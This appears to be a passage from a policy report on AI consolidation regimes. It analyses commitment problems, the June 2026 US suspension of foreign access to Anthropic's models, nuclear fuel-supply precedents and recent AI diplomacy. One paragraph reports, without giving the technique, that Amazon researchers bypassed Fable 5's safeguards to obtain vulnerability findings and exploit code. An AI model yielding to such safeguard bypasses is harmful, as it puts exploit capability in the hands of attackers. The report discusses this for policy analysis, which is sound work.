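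Some of the model's other conditions are easier to judge. AI is already useful across the economy, so China would have good reason to continue research even if it had no hope of making the decisive breakthrough first. The Hopeless Laggard effect is therefore unlikely, and unless α is already too high for any deal, a deal would have to rely on the narrower Goldilocks range. The stakes are probably high enough, but a pact would work only if the decisive discovery were also a long way off. A government that thinks AGI is only a year or two away would expect to receive very few discoveries before the leader won.

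Chinese developers already learn a great deal from American ones without any pact. If ideas spread as freely as Gan's scenario assumes, China would soon have America's older methods anyway, so the United States would lose little by sharing them and China would gain little by promising restraint in return. China would gain more from methods that American companies had kept secret, but American officials would be least willing to share those.

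Hostility between the two countries makes the choice harder. China may be close to the capable but frustrated laggard that Stafford and colleagues consider most dangerous. If so, keeping it slightly behind could be riskier than letting it catch up. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their model to decide which side to help, and suggest that reducing hostility may work better than adjusting the gap.

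Judging by the model, a supply of useful knowledge could persuade China where a dividend or rented access would not, provided China kept the means to start racing again. A consolidation regime would try to remove those means by closing or monitoring China's largest data centres. If it succeeded, the United States would no longer have to fear a new race, and China would need some other reason to believe that it would keep receiving the discoveries.

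## Whether the leading state's promise can be believed

A state that closes its frontier programme to join the regime loses it at once but receives the benefits over many years. In that time, the leading state may become too strong for anyone to punish if it stops providing them. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but one can't bind itself to keep its part later. James Fearon made the idea central to the study of war in 1995, when he argued that a declining state may attack a rising one because the rising state cannot credibly promise to restrain itself once it is stronger.

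Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader pays a state every year to stay out of frontier development. If the leader stopped paying in the first year, it would lose 30 through retaliation by the state and its friends. That loss shrinks by 3 a year as the leader's advantage grows. The leader keeps paying as long as the loss would be at least as large as the payment.

| Annual payment | Years the leader keeps paying | Total the state receives |
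|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 70 |
| 15 | 6 | 90 |
| 18 | 5 | 90 |
| 25 | 2 | 50 |

A larger annual payment gives the leader more to save by stopping, so it stops paying sooner. Whatever the annual amount, the outside state receives no more than 90 in total. A state whose programme is worth 100 would therefore refuse any such offer, although it would accept 15 a year for twenty years if it could count on the money. Paying everything in advance wouldn't help either, as Stafford and Trager's model showed.

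In the extreme case, the leading state gains a decisive lead, an advantage so large that it could break any agreement without suffering for it. It might have weapons that no other state could counter and an economy that needed no foreign suppliers. A rival that expects this may refuse terms it would otherwise accept.

The leader might still keep its word. If AI made it enormously rich, a fixed payment that looks expensive today could become trivial. A promised share of the profits is less likely to become trivial, because it would grow with the leader's wealth. The leader's voters might also object to breaking the promise. But a rival would still be relying on the character of a future foreign government.

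### The order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to two leading models, which gave other governments some evidence of how reliable such access is. In April, Anthropic had unveiled Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and limited a preview to about 200 organisations through Project Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would join the programme. The EU first had to arrange a secure way to use the model, and Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported that an ENISA official had confirmed the agency did not yet have active access.

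On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners. Three days later the US government told the company to suspend access for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

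| Date (2026) | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Selected partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | More than 100 US organisations |
| 1 July | Users worldwide | US organisations, with talks continuing about others |
| 10 September | Users worldwide | ENISA as well |

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic says that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company has an interest in calling the flaw minor, but if it is right, foreign customers lost access over an ability they could easily find in other models.

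*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept access to the older Mythos preview. It describes ENISA as cut off, but the agency had no working access in early June, so the order probably blocked a service that Anthropic had promised but not yet begun to provide.

The European Commission responded within two days, mainly objecting that the US controls should not discriminate, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). On 15 June Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, called Europe an economic opportunity and not a security risk, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026). Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security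 risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reports that she also said the episode underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty and urged swift adoption of measures to reduce its dependence. A supplier that restricts access for safety can therefore strengthen the case for the independent projects that a consolidation regime is meant to prevent.

Washington relaxed the order for Americans first, clearing Mythos 5 on 26 June for more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) attributes the administration's approach to fear of misuse by military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries. Also on 26 June, OpenAI announced that it was delaying the full public launch of GPT-5.6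 at the government's request and limiting access to vetted partners.

### On what terms access returned

The US government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security problems, contribute to standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use. Anthropic also promised to let American officials test important new models before release and to provide computing power for the officials' research.

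Foreign customers got back a slightly different product. In more than 99 percent of cases, a new filter blocks the technique Amazon found, but the filter also stops harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic's published commitments don't give foreign governments advance notice of another suspension or a way to appeal it.

ENISA waited much longer than ordinary users. A Commission spokesman confirmed on 10 September that the agency had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not use. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that the two sides had spent months negotiating how far the agency could use the model. The wait continued for 72 days after the United States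 lifted its controls, so the controls explain only part of it.

Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argues in *The Anthropic episode* (2026) that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or other allies. He allows that it may have been either a legitimate or a disproportionate response to a cybersecurity problem. The facts mostly support him, since American users also lost access to the models and the government reversed itself within three weeks without asking Europe for anything. But a ministry that runs essential services on a foreign model needs to know whether those services will keep working, and a suspension would stop them whatever its motive.

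The episode is weak evidence about how the United States would behave under a treaty, because Europe had no agreement guaranteeing access and had given up nothing in exchange for it. It is stronger evidence about companies' promises, since one government order overrode Anthropic's offer to ENISA. Using several suppliers would help only if different governments controlled them. ENISA had access to OpenAI's latest models by September, but Washington had also restricted an OpenAI release in June.

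A government with an older model on its own machines could have coped with a three-week interruption. Permanent refusals are a different risk, and nuclear suppliers have a longer record of them.

### Nuclear fuel that did not arrive

In the early 1970s the United States enriched nearly all the uranium for power reactors outside the communist world. Its Atomic Energy Commission had encouraged other countries to rely on this supply. In July 1974 the commission found that it had sold all its capacity, so it stopped signing new contracts and made existing ones for dozens of foreign reactors conditional. This happened because American planners had promised more than they could deliver, not because of any quarrel with the customers.

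Brazil, one of the affected customers, signed a deal with West Germany in 1975 that included enrichment and reprocessing technology as well as reactors. Brazil had other reasons to want that technology, but doubts about the American fuel supply made the purchase easier to defend. An AI provider could run short in the same way, especially if it promised computing power years before building the data centres.

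India had a firmer promise from the United States, which agreed in 1963 to supply enriched uranium for two reactors at Tarapur for thirty years. India agreed to run them only on American fuel. The plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test came from a different reactor, but in 1978 Congress began requiring all customers to accept full safeguards, and India refused. President Carter pushed one last shipment through in 1980, and in 1982 the two governments agreed that France would take over the supply.

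Americans could argue that India had broken faith first by using a peaceful programme to make an explosive. Indians could answer that Tarapur itself was under safeguards and that Congress had added a condition fifteen years after the deal. India learned from this dispute, and when it negotiated its later nuclear deal with the United States, it obtained American support for a fuel reserve that would last through future interruptions. An AI agreement could easily produce a similar dispute, since the provider will want to tighten its conditions as models become more dangerous.

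Iran tried to secure its supply of enriched uranium through ownership. In 1975 the Shah's government acquired an indirect stake of about 10 percent in Eurodif, a company building an enrichment plant in France, with a right to the same share of its output. It also lent $1 billion towards the plant. After the 1979 revolution the new government cancelled much of the nuclear programme and stopped its payments. When Iran later asked for its uranium, France refused. The two countries settled their financial dispute in 1991. France repaid about $1.6 billion, and Iran kept its shares but still received no uranium.

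Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as a reason to enrich uranium at home. The case is less one-sided than they suggest, because Iran broke its contracts too. Still, it shows how limited a minority shareholder's power is when the plant is on another state's territory. Iran eventually recovered money, which it could pursue as an ordinary debt, but it could not make France hand over enriched uranium, a strategic material.

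### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA's fuel bank is meant to protect states from such failures. The investor Warren Buffett pledged $50 million towards it in 2006 through the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, on condition that governments contribute another $100 million. The agency's board approved the plan in 2010. The bank opened at a metal plant in eastern Kazakhstan in 2017, and two shipments filled it in late 2019. It can hold 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fill a large reactor once or keep it running for about three years.

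The agency owns the uranium, so a supplier cannot withdraw it after a disagreement. The board also set the conditions for access in advance. A state must show that it cannot buy fuel in the normal way, have safeguards on all its nuclear material, and have no unresolved safeguards dispute before the board. The state pays the market price and does not have to renounce enrichment.

These conditions exclude the states whose behaviour causes the most concern. India, for example, would have had no claim on the bank after 1978. The bank therefore best suits a state that follows the rules but gets caught in a political dispute or a shortage. It also relies on others to deliver usable fuel, because the uranium must go to a factory that can make fuel rods for the customer's reactor, and shipments out of Kazakhstan must pass through Russia or China.

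An AI version of a nuclear fuel bank could hold model weights and chips in a neutral country, under an international agency that would release them if a provider cut off a compliant state. Models and chips would age much faster than uranium, which is still good fuel after ten years in storage. A two-year-old model may be worse than one that anybody can download. The provider would therefore have to deposit each new model soon after finishing it and keep replacing the chips. If the provider stopped, the bank would protect a state for several months but not for a decade.

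### What Ukraine and Libya gave up

Governments that consider disarming also look at what happened to states that did. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, although Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain pledged to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

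The Budapest Memorandum never obliged the United States or Britain to fight for Ukraine. It was deliberately worded to give "assurances" rather than the guarantees that members of a military alliance receive. The exchange of Ukraine's warheads for reactor fuel went better. Under a separate statement of January 1994, Russia was to deliver fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium within ten months, while Ukraine was to send at least 200 warheads to Russia. Each side could monitor the other's deliveries and stop its own if the other stopped. All the warheads had left Ukraine by mid-1996, but the promise to respect its borders had no similar protection.

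Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American and British teams removed the nuclear equipment, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions and restored diplomatic relations. In 2011 NATO aircraft bombed Muammar Gaddafi's forces during an uprising, and rebels killed him that October. North Korea's government said during the bombing that the earlier deal had been a way of disarming Libya before invading it.

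A usable nuclear weapon might have deterred NATO, but Libya was many years from building one, and nobody had promised to protect Gaddafi from his own population. These qualifications matter less to a government deciding whether to disarm, because both cases still suggest that gratitude fades and the other side's leaders change. China would also be giving up far more than Libya did.

### Devices that limit what a betrayal costs

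A regime could copy the exchange of fuel for warheads by dividing the bargain into small steps. China might first pause its largest training runs while keeping its staff and data centres, and close facilities only after it had received the benefits promised in return. If the leading state stopped delivering them, China could resume training.

This lowers how much trust China needs. In the earlier example, refusing was worth 69 to the rival. Suppose a better offer, such as real influence over the project, is worth 100 if the leader honours it. If a broken promise would leave the rival with only 5, it would need to believe the leader was more than 67 percent likely to keep its word before accepting. If restarting its programme would leave it with 40 instead, just over 48 percent would be enough.

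However, an idle programme loses value as researchers leave and chips become obsolete, while the leader keeps working. If the rival could fall back on only 20 by the time of the breach, it would again need a chance of about 61 percent. The steps therefore protect the rival best if the leader slows down too. They would stop protecting it if the leader gained a decisive lead, because the rival's programme would then be too outdated for resuming it to threaten the leader. The last step is the most dangerous, since no further delivery depends on it.

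In escrow, a third party holds something valuable and releases it if one side breaks the deal. The leading state might deposit a large sum that China would receive if the promised services stopped. China would then be compensated without needing the leader's consent, but only for losses that money can repair.

Whoever holds the money must also resist pressure from the leader. In September 2023, as part of a prisoner exchange, about $6 billion of Iranian money moved from South Korea to restricted accounts in Qatar. A month later, after Hamas attacked Israel, American officials said that Iran would not get access to it for the time being. A state with a decisive lead in AI could put much more pressure on a neutral bank. The money might also buy little by then if the leader controlled the most valuable goods.

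### Weights, machines and shares abroad

Holding a copy of the model weights, and the chips to run it, protects an outside state's access to AI better than a contract does. The copy would remain useful for a while even if the leading state gained a decisive advantage, but the leading state might then be able to disable the machines or get ahead with systems that the copy could not match.

Regular deliveries would reduce that danger. If members received every new model within three months, a leader that stopped delivering would begin with an advantage of about three months, and members would notice the missed delivery. This would give members real protection if progress is steady, but if AI starts improving itself quickly, three months may be enough for the leader to gain a decisive lead. Such frequent deliveries would also amount to power sharing and carry the same risks.

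Computing power abroad gives members a different kind of security when the project depends on it. If half of the project's chips were in other member countries, those governments could shut down half of its capacity in response to a breach. This increases the harm that retaliation would do to the leader, which fell each year in the opening example. The protection ends once the leader has built enough replacements at home. Chips that only serve local customers give members much less leverage, because the leader can do without them.

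Equity gives an outside state a claim on profits and perhaps voting rights. It also gives the leader's companies a reason to treat foreign owners fairly, since they may want to raise money again. But shareholders' rights depend on the courts and government of the country where the company operates. That government could block dividends, cancel foreign votes or move the important work into a military programme in which nobody else owns shares. Equity would probably be among the first protections to fail once the leader had a decisive lead, unless the shareholders also held something the project needed.

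### Treaties and inspectors

A ratified treaty would bind the United States more firmly than a president's promise. The Senate never ratified the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and President Trump left it in 2018. A treaty needs two thirds of the senators voting, so a ratified promise would have backing from both parties. The treaty could also bar officials from suspending access without following an agreed procedure, which might have changed what happened in June.

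A later US government can withdraw from even a ratified treaty or override it in domestic law. President Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a Senate vote, after giving the required six months' notice. Congress can also pass a law that overrides an earlier treaty within the United States, and Congress changed the terms at Tarapur. An AI treaty could require a notice period longer than other members would need to restart their programmes. This would give them time to prepare if the leading state respected the treaty, but a state with a decisive lead could ignore the whole treaty, including the notice period.

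International oversight would let members check whether the leading state was keeping its promises. Inspectors in the project's data centres could look for undeclared models, check that foreign users received the promised capacity, and report when a training run came close to an agreed limit. The inspections would have to cover the leading state as thoroughly as everyone else, which great powers have usually refused.

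Accurate inspections do not by themselves make a state keep its promise. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was respecting the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal, and the United States left anyway. Oversight is most valuable before the leading state has a decisive lead, when members that receive a warning can still withhold chips, resume their own work or shut down machines on their territory. After that, the leader could shut inspectors out, and even if it let them in, they might correctly report a breach to governments that could do nothing about it.

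### A promise built into the AI

Most of these devices weaken as the leader gets stronger, but a more speculative one might not. The project could train its AI to refuse orders that would break the agreement, such as orders to help attack a member or cut off its services. If the leader's power came mainly from that AI, the leader would need the AI's help to break the agreement.

Members would need proof that the refusal was real and would last. They would have to inspect the training, make sure that the leader had no second model without the restriction, and prevent it from retraining the first one. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee all of this. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to users who try to get around its safeguards, and the leader could do much more than an ordinary user because it could change the model itself. Several governments could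 hold the keys needed to alter or run the model, but the leader would have to accept that arrangement while it still needed their cooperation.

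## How governments have answered the offers made so far

No government has been offered benefits in return for closing its frontier programme. Since 2025 governments have instead offered each other membership of new organisations, American chips and models, places in supply-chain groups, and joint statements on safety. A state can accept any of these and remain free to race. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the rival refused an offer worth 41 because racing was worth 69 to it, but it would have accepted an offer worth 1 if it could have kept racing. A long list of signatories therefore helps to show what governments want, but is little evidence of what they would want in return for restraint.

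| Offer | What members get | What they are asked for | Who accepted | Who is outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export deals (from 2025) | Chips, models, financing | Security rules, sometimes investment | UAE and Saudi Arabia, among others | China |
| Pax Silica (December 2025) | Cooperation on chip, AI and mineral supplies | Support for a nonbinding declaration | 24 signatories, including the EU | China |
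| World AI Cooperation Organization (July 2026) | Cooperation, help for poorer countries | Support for shared principles | 29 states, including China, Russia and Brazil | US and other Western states |
| Finnish and Norwegian call (September 2026) | No specific benefit | Support for control of frontier models | 22 countries and the European Commission | US and China |
| US-China dialogue (September 2026) | Information about risks and incidents | The same in return | US and China | All others |
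| Paris Declaration (November 2026) | Shared test methods and warnings | Testing, disclosure, incident reports | Nine governments, nine companies | US and China |
| Nine-government accord (November 2026) | Joint protection of AI technology and supplies | A part in that protection | US and eight partners | China |

### China's organisation in Shanghai

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and for a year no country formally announced that it would join. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*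 (Stan, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

According to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026), WAICO will follow the purposes of the UN Charter and a principle of "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits". China uses the same formula for the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of infrastructure projects abroad. The Foreign Ministry says WAICO should spread the gains from AI and narrow the divide between countries. The reported terms do not commit China to supply a stated number of chips, a particular model or a sum of money, and they do not limit what members may develop.

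Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) summarises a discussion held a week after the signing. Some participants thought WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments. They also noted that few African countries had joined, which is fair if the count is ten out of 54. China's planning agency published an action plan for AI cooperation at the same conference, covering eight areas including computing power and security. But participants suggested that China had so far helped other countries more by releasing open-weight models than by making diplomatic promises.

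Anyone can download those models, so a state doesn't have to join WAICO to get the most useful thing China provides. Early civil nuclear help was a weak inducement to join the treaty for the same reason, since suppliers also gave it to states outside. WAICO membership could become more attractive if Chinese companies held back their best models, because China could in principle give them to members first. Participants in the Brookings discussion had noticed a shift towards staged releases under commercial pressure.

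### Shared benefits and equal rights

China set out its general position in October 2023 in its Global AI Governance Initiative. It called for all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, to have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' development, and technological monopolies that disrupt the supply chain. It also called for AI to remain under human control at all times, and supported testing systems according to their level of risk. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, with American support, a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity.

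A second Chinese text, the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, presents China as a champion of cooperation. Just Security observes that China came to present itself this way in direct opposition to American export controls. According to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action*, China promotes computing power and data under each state's control, while the United States promotes private enterprise and alliances among democracies.

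When these texts mention shared benefits, they mostly mean benefits for developing countries. They don't specify what China would accept in return for stopping its own frontier work. The claim to equal rights is also hard to reconcile with a regime that reserves frontier development for an American-led project, such as the one in Forethought's plan. It would be easier to reconcile with a halt that applied to everyone, or with a joint project in which China had equal authority. The principle of equality suits China while it is slightly behind, and China might interpret it differently if it took the lead.

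China's emphasis on development suits the governments it is addressing. Brookings reports that in consultations for the UN's 2026 dialogue on AI governance, governments ranked capacity-building first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first. A regime that offered only protection from catastrophe would therefore not meet most governments' first priority.

### American chips and supply-chain groups

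In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications, and the government can support those it selects with loans and other financing. The order is meant to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. It includes no condition that buyers stop training their own models.

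The United Arab Emirates had already negotiated its own deal. In May 2025 it and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of power, as much as the training run that Belfield imagined for 2030. The Emirates promised to align its security rules more closely with American ones, to keep American technology from being diverted, and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

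G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Its concessions and those of the UAE government are the best evidence so far for Belfield's view that access to chips can change a state's behaviour. But the United States used this influence to win an ally away from China and protect American technology. It left the UAE free to develop AI, and a five-gigawatt campus there could make a later ban on frontier training harder to negotiate. The UAE also kept using Chinese AI. In September 2025 G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, which they had built on open weights from the Chinese company Alibaba.

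Pax Silica, a group of countries that want secure supplies of semiconductors, AI and rare earths, requires less of its members. The State Department launched it in December 2025, and its founding declaration is nonbinding. Ten new partners joined at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and Kazakhstan. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

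The money on offer is modest. In July the State Department invited applications for three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million. The upper figure is a tenth of what the *Blueprint* gives as the cost of a leading training run in 2025. The agreements are for a system that would verify the origin of chips, AI equipment and minerals and speed up their shipment, starting with a test at Panama's ports. Such a system could one day support a chip registry like Belfield's. Several participants in the Brookings discussion questioned what Pax Silica had to offer without a public plan.

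Many signatories reportedly wanted reassurance about their continued access to American frontier models, but the reported results of the summit included no guarantee of access. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands had joined while the June order was still keeping Fable 5 offline. Their decision suggests that an unreliable supplier can still attract partners when membership requires little of them, but it doesn't suggest that they would close their own laboratories on the same terms.

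In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. Such an accord could help a consolidation regime enforce its trade rules if the members controlled enough of the chip supply. The accord makes no offer to China, and might encourage the country to replace foreign suppliers faster.

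### Calls for control without the leading powers

In September 2026 Finland and Norway issued a call for control of frontier AI models. Twenty-two countries and the European Commission joined it, but the United States and China, which would have to change most, did not. Most of the states asking for control have no frontier programme. This is almost the reverse of the nuclear negotiations of the 1960s, in which the superpowers pressed other states to accept limits.

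The call still helps a regime's designers because it identifies governments that already want some kind of limit. They may need less compensation for giving up frontier development than those that see AI mainly as an economic opportunity. But it is easy to support controls on another country's companies, and none of these governments has had to say whether it would accept an American-led monopoly as the means of control.

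The Paris Declaration followed on 9 November. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere, but not Google, Meta or any Chinese company.

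Governments, researchers and developers promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and share test methods in a public repository. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, support independent evaluation where appropriate, and have a way to shut models down, including during training. The signatories also want faster warnings of serious incidents and confidential channels for whistleblowers.

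The shutdown promise comes closest to what a consolidation regime would require. It obliges a developer to be able to stop a model, but it does not define when the developer must do so or give any other signatory the power to order a stop. The declaration sets no limit on training and no penalty for breaking a promise. National authorities would establish or recognise the safety standards, so a company's obligations would depend heavily on its home government.

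That is a problem for the American companies that signed, because their government didn't sign. Their promises could still improve testing and let outside states benefit from results they would not otherwise see. But the June order showed that a company's signature can't replace a commitment by the state that controls the company.

The benefits also give China little reason to accept limits. If the signatories publish test methods in an open repository, China can use them without joining.

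### What the United States and China agreed

The two leading powers, the United States and China, have meanwhile dealt with each other directly. In September 2026 they held the first dialogue on AI under the Trump administration's trade talks with China, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The dialogue is meant for exchanging views on risks and benefits, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

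*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The American one is nearly identical but calls the technology "super intelligence". President Trump prefers that name for AI in general, so its use does not mean that the governments have agreed to negotiate about systems far beyond human ability. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, although some experts valued the new working groups as a way to stop problems from escalating.

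A recent near-accident may partly explain American and Chinese interest in the channel. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, recounts a CNN report that an AI tool used by American special forces wrongly identified a Chinese cargo ship as carrying nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst rejected the tool's finding. Neither government has publicly connected the episode with the channel, but the risk of such errors is a reason both might want one even while they compete.

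The channel's rules were still unclear in November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the announcement did not specify which incidents would be serious enough to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that no public statement had specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Huxiu reports that the two sides disagree over who decides what counts as a serious threat, and that China insists neither side should define the threshold alone.

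The threshold matters because a warning can reveal a government's progress, as in Ding's model of safety warnings, so each side has a reason to report little and demand more from the other. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Wallstreetcn article by a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposes that China and the United States first agree on a shared way of grading risks, then on deadlines and consequences for failing to report.

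### What November added

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American aims for the dialogue with China. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development.

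Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed at least "minimum guardrails" would be good, but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports that Trump rejected strong regulation of AI the same day. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

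The military understanding appears to go further than the one from November 2024, in which Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean that an officer chooses each target or merely approves a list, and Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Compliance would be difficult to check in any case, because an inspector would need to see how military commands use their software.

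The separate exchange of experts and officials produced fewer visible results. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri, still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. Abiri suggests that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be a more demanding subject than incident reports, because it would affect how companies in both countries work, but much less demanding than a ban on frontier training.

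### What the rivals have asked of each other

The United States has asked China to exchange testing methods, and to warn it of accidents, and wants China to stop what it regards as theft. On 8 September, according to Huxiu, three American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models. China still took part in the talks later that month. It has asked for equal standing in defining incidents and a full part in discussing the rules. Neither country has publicly asked the other to close a frontier programme or limit the size of its training runs.

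They have also kept the most promising inducement, access to advanced chips, out of the talks. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that chip export controls were not on the September agenda. CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, an analysis of the May summit, found that the new Board of Trade was aimed at non-sensitive goods and left chips, AI and export controls to be handled elsewhere. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington announced tighter restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips.

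Belfield hoped that China might accept safeguards in exchange for looser chip controls. The United States has neither offered that trade nor asked for the safeguards, so the idea is untested. Its tighter controls could make a later offer more valuable by leaving China with fewer chips. They could also convince Chinese leaders that the restrictions are meant to be permanent, which would give China more reason to build its own chip supply than to negotiate.

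A trade between the United States and China might be possible, because each restricts something the other needs. China controls much of the world's supply of rare earths, and the United States has pressed it to restore shipments. The two governments were also discussing tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods on each side. They can evidently bargain in small, matching steps over ordinary goods. Matching steps would be much harder to find for AI, since the leader and the laggard would be giving up programmes of different value and neither could easily check the other's programme.

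### Whether states can join both sides

Other countries can easily accept parts of both the American and Chinese offers. In 2024 the United States and China each sponsored a UN resolution on AI, and the General Assembly adopted both without a vote. The UAE obtained American chips while its developers used Chinese model weights. Participants in the Brookings discussion said that several companies were turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable, or were combining the two.

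Formal memberships are more divided. AsiaOne names six WAICO founders outside Africa and Asia, and none of them was among the countries that joined Pax Silica in June. The EU took part in an American supply-chain group and supported a call for control that Washington did not join, but this is different from signing up with both rivals. Some Brookings participants feared that Pax Silica and WAICO together would harden the division into two camps.

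Competition seems to bring states better offers, but there is less evidence that it lets them dictate terms. Abu Dhabi had bought Chinese equipment, so it could offer Washington its removal, and it received chips and investment. The European governments that worried about access to frontier models had less to trade, or at least did not use what they had. Even the Netherlands, home of ASML, joined Pax Silica without any reported guarantee of model access.

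This competition increases what a consolidation regime must offer states in return for restraint. In the earlier example, once free models were available, joining was worth 43 to a middle power and refusing was worth 37.5. Suppose that a Chinese programme offers the same state help worth 6 on condition that it stays out of the regime. Refusing is then worth 43.5, so the state no longer joins. If it could keep the Chinese help as a member, joining would be worth 49 and it would sign. A regime that forces countries to choose a side may therefore have to offer them more than one that lets them keep both suppliers.

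### No frontier programme has closed

No signatory to any of these arrangements has agreed to give up a frontier programme, and most had none to give up. China founded WAICO, and Chinese companies continued to release leading open-weight models. France and Canada signed the Paris Declaration alongside Mistral and Cohere, two of the companies that had been trying to reach the frontier. The declaration does not prevent them from trying again or joining a project like the one in the *Blueprint*.

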